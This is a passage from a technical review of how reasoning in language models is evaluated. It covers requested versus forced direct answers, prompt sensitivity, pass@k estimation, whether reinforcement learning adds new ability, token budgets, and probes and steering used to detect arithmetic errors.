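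Finding self-correction in a base model therefore rules out that model's own RL as the source, but doesn't show that ordinary text was enough to produce it. The OLMo-2 experiments with inserted errors give better evidence on that point because they use checkpoints from before mid-training, though the pre-training text could still have included worked reasoning. A study that reports that an ability was already present in the base model should state whether the training data included reasoning traces and, if possible, which models wrote them.

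### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Prompts can also distort comparisons between models that have learned to follow instructions. Many studies measure the gain from a chain of thought as the difference between a model's accuracy when told to reason step by step and its accuracy when told to give only the answer. This difference is misleading if the model reasons in both cases.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons of this general kind and found that only four had prevented the model from reasoning in its direct answer. They then tested 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters under three conditions, using 24 randomly drawn prompt templates for each:

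- **Chain of thought.** The prompt told the model to think step by step.
- **Requested answer.** The prompt told the model to give only its final answer, without any working.
- **Forced answer.** The prompt was the same, but the researchers prefilled the start of the answer box and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

Although the prompt asked for no working, 43% of the answers on GSM8K and MATH-500 were longer than 16 tokens. On GSM8K, some models never gave such long answers and others always did. A language model judged a sample of the answers and found at least one step of reasoning in about two thirds of the long ones on these two tests, and in at most 1% of the short ones. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were long.

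The reasoning made these long answers more accurate. On the MATH-500 questions where models gave long answers, the requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% with a chain of thought. Subtracting the requested score removes much of the effect the study is meant to measure.

The most accurate model tested was Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. Ariel and colleagues found that a chain of thought raised its MATH-500 score by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. The first figure probably understates how much the model benefits from writing out its reasoning, because 79% of its requested answers were long, and every long one that the judge read contained reasoning.

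Models differ in how often they reason without being asked, so the choice of comparison also changes how they rank. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of open models to see which gained more. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed the result for 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Some reversals involved tiny differences, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs that differed by more than 5 points under both methods also changed order. Changing only the template reversed 4% to 8% of pairs.

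The choice between requesting and forcing a direct answer also affects claims about emergence, such as the claim that a chain of thought helps large models more than small ones. On MATH-500, this trend held in seven of eight model series with requested answers but in only four with forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six with requested answers and in all eight with forced ones.

A test of self-correction might compare answers after the instruction "check your work" with answers after no instruction, and find little difference. If the model already checks its work without being told to, this result does not show that checking is useless.

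### A correction and where it fails

Ariel and colleagues propose a way to estimate one kind of gain from the other. Let C be a model's accuracy with a chain of thought, F its accuracy with forced answers, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If long requested answers are as accurate as a chain of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, the requested accuracy is wC + (1 − w)F. The gain over requested answers is then

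C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F)

For Qwen4-Max, w is 0.79 and C − F is 16.0 points, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over requested answers. The measured gain was 2.7 points. A researcher can find w by counting tokens, without marking any answers.

Among the open models on MATH-500, the correction reduced the number of pairs of models in the wrong order from 84 to 24 out of 406. On GSM8K, it reduced the number only from 83 to 48. The correction's premise is only roughly true. For the median model on MATH-500, long requested answers closed just under half of the gap between forced answers and a chain of thought. Models also tended to give long answers to harder questions, so the long and short answers come from sets of questions that aren't comparable.

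The correction failed on HotpotQA, a test in which models combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many of its answers are long names, so an answer of more than 16 tokens often contained no reasoning. A chain of thought also had a median gain of only 0.7 points there, so small differences could change the order. On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction helped only under a marking rule that accepted right answers in the wrong format.

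### Whether a forced answer is natural

Forcing an answer prevents reasoning, but it may also disturb the model in other ways. Few users write the start of the model's reply and cut it off a few words later, so one could object that the forced score is an artefact and only the requested score is meaningful.

One model in the study supports the objection. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave long answers to only 4% of the MATH-500 questions when asked for the answer alone, so spontaneous reasoning can hardly have affected its requested score. Yet it scored 36.2% with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones, so starting the reply for it must have helped for some other reason.

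Answer format explains part of these differences on some tests. A forced answer starts inside the box that the marking program checks, while a requested answer may appear outside it. On HotpotQA, forced answers were almost 10 points more accurate than requested ones when the program accepted only boxed answers, but the gap was only about 2 points when it also accepted answers outside the box.

For most models, however, forcing an answer seems to cause little distortion. If the distortion were large, forced answers should differ in accuracy from short requested answers to the same questions, since neither contains reasoning. In the median model, the difference was 0.1 points on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GSM8K. Without the unusual Qwen model, about 18% of pairs still changed order on each of these tests. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ariel and colleagues also restricted the model to the available answer options,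 which removes any problem of format, and 21% of pairs changed order.

The better method depends on the purpose. A developer whose product will add an instruction to answer briefly to users' questions should test the model with that instruction and allow any reasoning it adds. A researcher who wants to know what written reasoning contributes needs a condition without it, which forced answers approximate better. Forced answers are also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On GSM8K, rewording the request for a direct answer reversed 13% of pairs with requested answers and 1% with forced ones.

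Forcing a short answer requires prefilling (writing the start of the model's response), which most closed models don't allow. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers also no longer let users turn reasoning off. With such models, researchers may only be able to ask for a short answer, and they should at least report how often the response was long anyway.

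### Templates and worked examples

The templates in that study differed in wording and layout but all required the same answer format, and the models had learned to follow instructions. Larger changes to the prompt affect base models much more strongly. The next table gives scores from Wang and colleagues for five base models on MATH-500, without any cue. The first prompt specifies an answer on its own line, the second specifies an answer in a box, and the third gives four worked examples before the question.

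| Base model | Answer on its own line | Answer in a box | Four worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 42.2% | 35.2% | 38.8% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 69.8% | 46.0% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6% | 54.9% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.3% | 72.2% | 52.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 19.3% | 20.9% | 38.0% |

Olmo-3-32B is 14 points ahead of Qwen3-14B under the first prompt and 26 points behind under the second. The worked examples nearly double SmolLM3's score but lower Olmo-3-32B's by 25 points compared with the first prompt. Each prompt alone gives a clear ranking of the five models, but another prompt could overturn it.

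Worked examples show a base model what kind of text to write, so their content matters. Yandex's engineers found that longer worked solutions in the examples generally raised MATH-500 scores, by amounts that varied between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a much larger model than Yandex's, scored close to zero on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test, without an example and solved 38.1% of the problems with one.

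An example in the prompt can also keep a model from reasoning for as long as it otherwise would. This changed how much Yandex's reasoning stage appeared to help on LiveCodeBench, where a problem counted as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded.

| Prompt | Before the reasoning stage | After it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 37.1% | 80.9% | 43.8 points |
| One worked example | 63.1% | 69.0% | 5.9 points |

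Before the stage, the example raised the score by 26 points, because the model could solve many of the problems but seldom approached them properly without being shown how. After the stage, the same example lowered the score by 12 points. Most of the 43.8-point gain therefore came from the model doing without an example what it could already do with one. The stage also added some ability. After Yandex gave both checkpoints the same fine-tuning, the later one scored 6.6 points higher on another programming test with one attempt per problem.

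Examples that show only answers can discourage reasoning. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions with bare answers before each new question. The models copied the style, and the share of requested answers that were long fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Average accuracy fell by 5.7 points with requested answers, because the models reasoned less, but rose by 2.9 points with forced answers, where the models could not reason even without the examples. Whether examples appear to help or harm therefore depends on what the model would have done without them.

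### Reporting the prompt and the search for it

Since no single prompt is fair to every model, a study should test several and report the spread of scores as well as the average. The prompts should differ in more than punctuation. Base models should be tested both with and without worked examples in the prompt. When two checkpoints change rank from one prompt to another, the difference between their scores is poor evidence that an ability emerged at the later one.

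A study that searches for a good prompt or cue should state how many candidates it tried, how many replies it sampled, and whether it used the right answers. Wang and colleagues compared their cues with openings found by GEPA, a program that uses a language model to improve prompts. On MATH-500, Olmo-3-7B scored 67.0% with GEPA's best opening and 77.9% with the cue. GEPA had access to the right answers, and the search for cues did not. However, GEPA was limited to 5,000 replies, while the search for cues used about 9,600 (16 replies for each of 20 openings on each of 30 problems). The researchers also ran GEPA only once per model, so the comparison does not establish which method is better in general.

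Every model in a comparison should get equal effort in choosing its prompt and opening words. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the base version of Olmo-3-7B scored 73.6% on MATH-500 with its cue, and the RL version scored 77.5% with the same cue. Without the cue, the RL version scored 52.8%, so comparing that score with the base version's 73.6% would wrongly suggest that RL had made the model much worse. The RL version had trained with a different prompt, and under that prompt the cue made almost no difference to its score.

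Researchers should choose a cue on one set of questions and report its score on another. Suppose each of 20 cues gives a model a 20% chance of solving any problem on a 30-problem test such as AIME. A researcher who tries each cue once and reports only the best score can expect to report about 34%, and the extra 14 points come from luck. Wang and colleagues avoided this by choosing their cues on training problems and then using the same cue for every problem in the test.

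## Repeated sampling, token budgets and what training adds

A better prompt can bring out an ability that a model seldom uses. Repeated sampling can reveal such an ability without changing the prompt. A researcher draws many replies to the same question and checks whether any is right. This method can also test what RL adds. If RL only makes a model use its existing abilities more often, the starting model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. But if the model learns something new from RL, it should solve problems that the starting model keeps failing.

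### At least one right answer in k attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table shows pass@k for three values of p.

| Chance that one attempt is right | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (a skill the model rarely uses) | 8% | 28% | 73% | 99% |
| 25% (a guess among four options) | 68% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
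| 0.1% (a random guess at an AIME answer) | 0.4% | 2% | 6% | 23% |

If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, a tester who samples only once will probably miss the skill, while one who samples 256 times will almost certainly find it. But taking more samples also raises the score that a model can get by luck. Random guessing on a four-option test will get about 99% of the questions right at least once in 16 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, yet random guessing would still solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts.

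Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a sample. They draw n replies to a question, where n is at least k, count the number c that are right, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. With eight replies, one of them right, 35 of the 70 ways to choose four leave out the right one, so the estimate of pass@4 is 50%. The simpler formula with p = 1/8 gives 41%. Its estimates are too low on average because (1 − p)ᵏ is curved, so the effects of overestimating and underestimating p don't cancel out.

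When k equals n, the formula gives 1 if any reply is right and 0 if none is. A pass@64 score based on 64 replies per question is therefore a single trial of each question. If each reply has a 2% chance of being right, two such trials of the same model would disagree about 40% of the time.

Pass@k has to be calculated separately for each question, because the average success rate does not determine it. For example, a model that is right half the time on every question has the same pass@1, 50%, as a model that always solves half the questions and never solves the others. But the first model's pass@8 is 99.6%, while the second's is still 50%.

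A high pass@k is useful in practice only when something can pick out the right answer, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a program. Without such a check, a user who receives 256 answers, five of them right, has no way to tell which five.

### Base models that overtake their RL versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used repeated sampling to argue that RL adds no reasoning beyond what the base model can already produce. The RL models scored higher with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but the base models scored higher once the number of attempts (k) reached the hundreds. Yang (2026) reports in *What Outcome RL Buys* that the problems the RL models solved were nearly a subset of those their base models solved. Yue and colleagues found that, with up to 1,024 attempts, at most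 1% of the problems in AIME 2024 and MATH-500 were solved by the RL model but not the base model.

An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100 and can't solve the other 20. After RL, it has a 60% chance on each of 60 problems and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 4% to 36%, but with more attempts its score can never exceed 60%, while the base model's approaches 80%. The base model moves ahead at about 28 attempts per problem.

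*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why RL makes little progress on the hardest problems. In GRPO, each of a group of attempts at a problem gets a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The size and direction of the training signal depend on the advantage, (r − r̄) / σ, where r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. (A small constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the rewards provide no training signal for that problem.

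If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure is 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ. In groups of eight, this is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 15% for one it solves 2% of the time, and 0.8% for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. Training therefore works mainly on problems the model can already solve fairly often. Training may also make the model's replies more alike, so that some of the base model's rare solutions disappear.

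Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that a right answer can come from wrong reasoning. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the chain of thought and the answer are right, and argued that RL does encourage correct reasoning. If a base model gives the right answer to a question 2% of the time, but reasons correctly in only half of those cases, its pass@64 is 73% and its CoT-Pass@64 is 47%.

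The objection weakens the claim that RL models solve only what their base models can. A base model might match an RL model's list of solved problems partly through lucky answers, especially on AIME with 1,024 attempts. But CoT-Pass@K needs a judge to assess the reasoning, and a larger k also gives the judge more chances to accept faulty reasoning. If a model can only guess among four options and the judge accepts 5% of its faulty explanations, each attempt has a 1.25% chance of counting as a success. In 256 attempts, the model has a 96% chance of at least one success.

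### Gains that remain at large k

Several groups reported in 2026 that training also raised scores at large k. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied RL directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. They describe a "discovery" phase, in which the model learns to solve more problems at pass@1024, followed by a longer "sharpening" phase, in which it improves within that wider range. If they are right, the result could depend on which checkpoints a researcher compares. Comparing the base model with an early checkpoint would show new problems solved, while comparing that checkpoint with the finished model would show only greater reliability.

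During the discovery phase, the model may still largely be learning to use abilities it already had. Tang and colleagues describe the phase as unlocking "dormant pathways". Their base model rarely reasoned step by step, and they designed the first stage of RL to favour longer replies, gradually raising the length limit. Some problems may have become solvable simply because the model started to write out its reasoning. Other base models needed only a two-token cue to do this.

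Cai and colleagues tried to make the hardest problems trainable. They sampled up to 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. They then took problems at the edge of the model's ability and fine-tuned it on 20 to 43 solutions written by a teacher model. After that they applied ordinary GRPO, and they repeated the whole process twice. The table shows pass@256 for three of their five models.

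| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary RL | Teacher solutions and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |

Across all five models and three tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points with the full method and fell by an average of 0.5 points with ordinary RL. But individual changes with ordinary RL ranged from −18.2 to +24.4 points, so whether it narrows or widens the range of solvable problems seems to depend heavily on the model.

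The researchers counted 538 problems that the starting models failed in all 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable after training. The totals imply that another 38 problems went from solvable to unsolved. A model that fails a problem 256 times could still have a true success rate of up to 1.2% at the 95% confidence level, so luck could explain some of the changes, but not an imbalance of 226 to 38.

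This is good evidence that training can raise pass@256, but weaker evidence about RL, because the researchers did not report a model that received only the teacher's solutions. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the count of unsolved problems before training is 86, but the published percentages imply 53. Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 score on MATH-500 after the full training is 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another.

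More importantly, some of the starting scores are too low to be credible measures of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model already trained to reason, got 15.2% on MATH-500 and close to zero on both AIME tests at pass@1. Even with 256 attempts, it solved only 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems and 10.0% of the 2025 ones, less than the 23% expected from guessing numbers at random. In Yang's tests of five reasoning models, some with only 1.5 billion parameters, 85% to 91% of finished MATH-500 replies were right. Cai's team probably used a token limit or answer format that didn't suit the model. Some of the gain in pass@256 may therefore come from learning to finish or format an answer.

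### Tools and a second kind of limit

When a model can use tools, its success depends on how many times it can use them in each attempt, as well as on the number of attempts. To find the nationality of a film's director, an AI agent may have to search for the director's name and then for that person. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts won't help much, because the agent can't write the second query until it has the result of the first. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measured PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of searching.

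They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 HotpotQA questions, one with RL and the other by fine-tuning on expert solutions. They then tested each on 100 mathematics problems without tools, 100 questions that needed two separate searches and 100 "bridge" questions, where the second search depended on the first. The next table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching on the HotpotQA questions.

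| Test | Starting model | Fine-tuned | RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the RL version scored 33.5% with one attempt, against 36.3% for the starting model, but was 4 points ahead with 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL taught the agent to solve questions beyond the starting model's ability.

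This difference is too small to support that conclusion. The two versions differed on six bridge questions, and a split of 5 to 1 or more uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. They also differed on six mathematics problems, although training had included no mathematics. Combining the two kinds of search question gives a split of 10 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. That suggests a real effect, but each version comes from a single training run.

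The loss of accuracy with one attempt is also odd, because the training had rewarded single-attempt accuracy. One possible explanation for both results is that the RL version tried more varied searches. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, it used 45.5 different sequences of queries on average, compared with 40.1 for the starting model and 14.7 for the fine-tuned version. More varied attempts help at large k even if the typical attempt is no better. Zhai and colleagues' own analysis is consistent with this explanation, since they describe RL as shifting probability among strategies the model already had.

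One formal definition of a model's capability boundary includes every problem the model could solve with unlimited attempts. Ordinary sampling gives almost any short answer some tiny probability, so by that definition, nearly every problem lies within nearly every model's boundary. In practice, a claim that a model "cannot" solve a problem has to refer to a specific number of attempts.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

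All these comparisons also depend on the token budget. A model that gets better at finishing within the budget will score higher even if its reasoning hasn't improved. Yang separates this effect from others by dividing the change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing measures whether the model answers within the budget, reliability measures whether its finished answers are right, and reach measures success on problems the other model could not solve.

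At a given budget, let f be the share of attempts that finish and r the share of finished attempts that are right. An unfinished attempt counts as wrong, so pass@1 = f × r. With 0 for the starting model and 1 for the RL model, the change in pass@1 is the sum of

Finishing: F = (f₁ − f₀) × r₁

Reliability: P = f₀ × (r₁ − r₀)

Suppose the starting model finishes half its attempts and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 30%. After RL, it finishes 80% and gets 65% of those right, for a score of 52%. Of the 22-point gain, 0.30 × 65 = 19.5 points come from finishing more attempts and 0.50 × 5 = 2.5 come from greater reliability on finished attempts. Multiplying the gain in finishing by the old reliability instead would give 18 and 4 points, so the split depends slightly on the order of calculation.

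The formula for reach separates out problems that one of the models apparently can't solve. Yang sampled eight attempts per problem. Let U be the problems on which the starting model finished all eight and got every one wrong, and let U′ be the corresponding problems for the RL model. If s₁(q) and s₀(q) are the two models' success rates on problem q, and n is the total number of problems, then

reach = (1/n) × [sum of s₁(q) over U − sum of s₀(q) over U′]

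The subtraction allows for chance. A model with a 10% success rate on a problem will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Two identical models would therefore each seem to solve some problems the other couldn't, but their average reach would be zero. Yang calculates finishing and reliability on the problems outside U and adds the subtracted amount back into reliability, so that the three parts sum exactly to the change in pass@1.

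Yang applied this method to 20 published RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and compared each with the model it had started from. The main tests were 300 physics problems and MATH-500. Two others, 671 harder physics problems and 276 recent contest problems, served as checks. All 20 models had trained on competition mathematics, and the training mixtures that developers described usually contained little or no physics.

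### What the budget changes

With budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the starting models finished only 12% to 65% of their physics attempts. At these budgets, changes in how often models finished made up 82% of the combined size of the finishing and reliability changes, counting losses as well as gains. The share was 92% on MATH-500 and 71% on physics, where finished answers are more often wrong.

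The starting models could solve many of these problems with more tokens. Yang used half the samples to pick problems on which the RL model finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, then scored both models on the other half so that lucky results wouldn't count twice. At 4,000 tokens, the RL model scored 68% and the starting model 44%, but the starting model reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems picked the same way at 8,000 tokens, the RL model scored 65% and the starting model 38%, which rose to 59% with more tokens.

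RL can make replies longer as well as shorter. ProRL v2, trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens, learned to fit its reasoning within that limit, while models trained with long limits often learned to write more. These models can then look worse than their starting models when a test has a tighter limit. Three of them scored lower than their starting models on physics at 16,000 tokens, but not at the limits used in their own training. The same can happen to a true base model such as Qwen2.5-7B, which finished 98% of its attempts within 2,000 tokens before RL and 65% afterwards.

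Yang also trained a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. After RL, its replies contained half as many backtracking words such as "wait" and "actually", but its accuracy did not change on problems it could finish both before and after training. Its score on new problems rose because it finished more often. Less reflection therefore went with a higher score, the opposite of the pattern in DeepSeek's "aha moment". Neither trend alone is enough to establish whether the model became better at correcting errors.

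The next table shows the average change on physics when Yang set the budget to each RL model's own training limit.

| RL models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose starting models often ran out of tokens | +7.8 points | +0.2 points |
| 16 whose starting models nearly always finished | +0.2 points | +3.2 points |
| All 20 | +1.7 points | +2.6 points |

The 0.2-point gain understates how much the first group's reliability improved, because the problems that a model newly finishes tend to be harder. On problems that both models finished, reliability rose by 2.1 points. Reliability also rose in all 16 other models, including on problems that both versions finished.

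### How much new ability the study found

Average reach on physics was only 0.3 points, and no model's reach exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four tests. At 16,000 tokens, the 18 smaller RL models together solved 392 physics problems that their starting models missed, but the starting models solved 457 that the RL models missed.

Yang looked more closely at 144 of the cases where only the RL model had succeeded and the starting model had finished every attempt. Yang gave the starting model 56 more attempts at each of 121 cases, and it solved 87. Another 22 no longer counted as exclusive successes when Yang generated new replies, and in nine the two models' answers differed only in form. In the other three, the RL model had got some physics right that the starting model had not. Yang read the remaining 23 cases without running the extra attempts and found two more like these, for a total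 of five out of 144.

These results support the view that RL mostly makes models more reliable, but the definition of reach favours that conclusion. It excludes any problem on which the starting model left even one of its eight attempts unfinished, even if it got all the others wrong. In a subset of 16 pairs, the excluded problems made up about a tenth of the gain where the starting model had enough tokens and a third where it did not. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved only 8% of the excluded problems that the RL models had got right in the first group, and 44% in the second. If the excluded problems counted as unsolved, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points, and no other model checked would exceed 2.

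Yang also asked language models to find the step that made the RL model's solution right and to look for it in the starting model's other attempts. In one check of 40 problems, they identified 26 decisive steps and found all of them in the starting model's attempts. But Yang had chosen problems that the starting model solved in one to four of its eight attempts, so we would expect its successful attempts to contain the necessary step. It is more informative about the nature of the improvement that 17 of the 26 steps also appeared in failed attempts, which did not follow them through. In 12 of the 40 cases, the only difference was in the answer's form or the marking, so part of the measured gain in reliability isn't better reasoning.

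The study's most important limitation is its choice of starting models. All 20 had already learned to reason at length, many from transcripts written by stronger reasoning models. Those transcripts may have taught the models abilities that RL would otherwise have had to add. The results therefore don't rule out a discovery phase in Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model, which began as a base model.

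Eight attempts are also too few to establish that a model can't solve a problem, as the 87 later successes show. The main physics set contained only problems that another reasoning model could sometimes solve, which left little room for gains in reach, although the harder set had no such filter. In Yang's small training run, repeated RL training on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on them from 10% to 28% but did not improve results on 293 other hard problems, which suggests that the effects of RL can be narrow.

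### Right every time

Greater reliability can matter as much to a user as new ability, but pass@k hides it at large k. The opposite measure is the chance that all k attempts are right, which is pᵏ if the attempts are independent. If c of n replies are right, the estimate of this chance is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, compare the two measures on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The Google benchmark has 544 questions in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and answered at least one question correctly in every family. They got all four right in 80.5% to 92.4% of families. Across all 18 models tested, the gap between the share of families with at least one correct answer and the share with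 all four correct ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Occasional slips would produce much of the gap for the best models. If errors were independent, models with accuracies of 96% to 98% would get four answers in a row right 85% to 92% of the time. If the same few families had caused all the errors, the scores would have been much closer to 97%. The models' mistakes therefore seem to be spread over many families, none of which is always too hard for them.

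The test probably exaggerates how often models fail on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved seeing something in an image, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

An all-correct measure is well suited to measuring self-correction. Suppose a model gets a problem right 90% of the time, then learns to repair half its errors and reaches 95%. Its pass@4 was already 99.99%, so it hardly changes, but the chance that all four attempts are right rises from 66% to 81%. Researchers studying large-k scores could conclude that such training had added nothing, although a user would notice the difference.

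### Choosing k and the token budget

The right measure depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Question | Measure | Token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model ever solve this? | Pass@k at large k, with a check of the reasoning | High enough for nearly all replies to finish |
| How often will one attempt succeed? | Pass@1, averaged over many samples | The limit that users will have |
| Can users rely on it every time? | Chance that all k attempts are right | The limit that users will have |
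| Did training make new problems solvable? | Problems gained and lost at large k, with fresh samples for each | At least the limit used in training |

If a model succeeds on a fraction p of attempts, a researcher needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, or about 300 when the success rate is 1%. A few lucky answers can make up the whole score, so the researcher should compare the result with what guessing would achieve and read the rare successful replies. Reporting the share of finished replies beside pass@1, as Yang recommends, shows whether one model is ahead because it reasons better or because it stops sooner.

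To compare models at a fixed amount of computation, evaluators should give them the same total number of tokens rather than the same number of attempts. Suppose one model succeeds 10% of the time with replies of 2,000 tokens, and another succeeds 30% of the time with replies of 8,000. With one attempt each, the second model is three times as likely to succeed. With 32,000 tokens each, the first has 16 attempts and an 81% chance of at least one success, while the second has four attempts and a 76% chance.

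When researchers compare continuations from just after a model's mistake with new attempts from just before it, they should likewise give each the same token budget.

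## Evidence from inside the model and from small interventions

The methods so far all judge a model by the text it writes. But a model that carries a wrong product through to its final answer may still have an internal signal that the product is wrong. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for such signals in its internal activity. They can also change that activity, or replace single words in a reply, and observe the effect.

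### Probes and steering

When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, and each produces 1,536 numbers per token.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. To build one for arithmetic errors, a researcher records the activations x just before the model writes each result and labels each result right or wrong. A fitting procedure then leaves the model unchanged and chooses weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for most errors and negative for most correct results.

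Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text. Researchers usually average the activations over cases where the model shows some behaviour, then subtract the average over cases where it doesn't, which gives a direction v. At one layer, they replace the activation x with x + αv, where α sets the strength of the change.

The standard objection to probes is that they may find information the model does not use. The activations after "327 + 471 =" must contain both numbers, so a powerful enough probe could add the numbers itself, even if the model never computed the sum. Interventions give better evidence. If pushing the activations in some direction changes the model's behaviour, and pushing them equally hard in a random direction does not, that direction affects the behaviour. But a strong push can put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

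### Detecting an error without correcting it

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested whether their probes were doing the arithmetic themselves. They collected 800 three-digit additions by Gemma 2 2B, half of them wrong. Probes on the last layers' activations at the equals sign predicted the first digit of the model's answer and of the right answer, each with more than 90% accuracy. Other probes predicted whether the model was about to make a mistake, also with more than 90% accuracy.

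The probes could read the digits of the two numbers at layer 5, but they could read the right answer only in much deeper layers. If the probes could add the digits themselves, they should have found the answer at layer 5. This is fairly good evidence that the model contributes something to the result, although the digits may also be easier to combine in later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the right answer.

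They then used a probe trained on bare sums to check the steps of word problems that require only addition. It flagged 200 of the 685 steps, of which 178 were wrong. The dataset's description suggests that about half of all the steps were wrong; if so, the probe missed nearly half of the errors. After each flagged step, a program added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the sum. With the best messages, the model corrected only 21 of the 178 flagged errors (11.8%) and changed none of the 22 correct steps that were flagged.

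Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.2, studied the same gap in small models that they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training text contained. A program generated word problems with correct solutions, in which each step names a quantity and then calculates it. The models' most common mistake was to name a quantity before calculating the others it depended on.

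Right after the model named a quantity, a probe predicted whether the model could calculate it yet. The probe was 99% accurate over all quantities but detected only about 60% of the model's mistakes. The overall accuracy is weak evidence about self-correction, because a model's mistakes are rare and occur where its internal signals are least reliable. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that probes could reveal some mistakes even before the model wrote its first step, so these mistakes were not just due to unlucky sampling.

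Ye and colleagues also used the probe to correct solutions as the model generated them. Whenever the probe flagged a step as wrong, the program deleted it and sampled a new one, up to ten times per solution. On one set of hard problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. An example shows why an imperfect detector helps so little. Suppose that at a difficult point the model picks a suitable quantity 10% of the time, and the probe flags 60% of the unsuitable choices and none of the suitable ones. Then 10% of attempts are right and pass, while 36% are wrong and pass, so the step that finally passes is right only 22% of the time.

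Changing the training text worked much better. When Ye and colleagues added wrong steps to the solutions, each followed by a backtracking marker and the right step, accuracy on the same problems rose from 78% to about 95%. They kept the number of training tokens the same, so these models saw fewer problems. The result suggests that a model can learn to detect errors from correct solutions alone, but needs examples of corrections to learn to correct them. Here the model only has to abandon a quantity it has just named, not find a wrong number several lines back.

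### What is latent in a base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning transcripts. They used GPT-4o to find points in 300 of the fine-tuned model's transcripts where it backtracked, or dropped one line of reasoning and tried another. They then ran the same transcripts through the base model and computed a direction from its activations shortly before these points.

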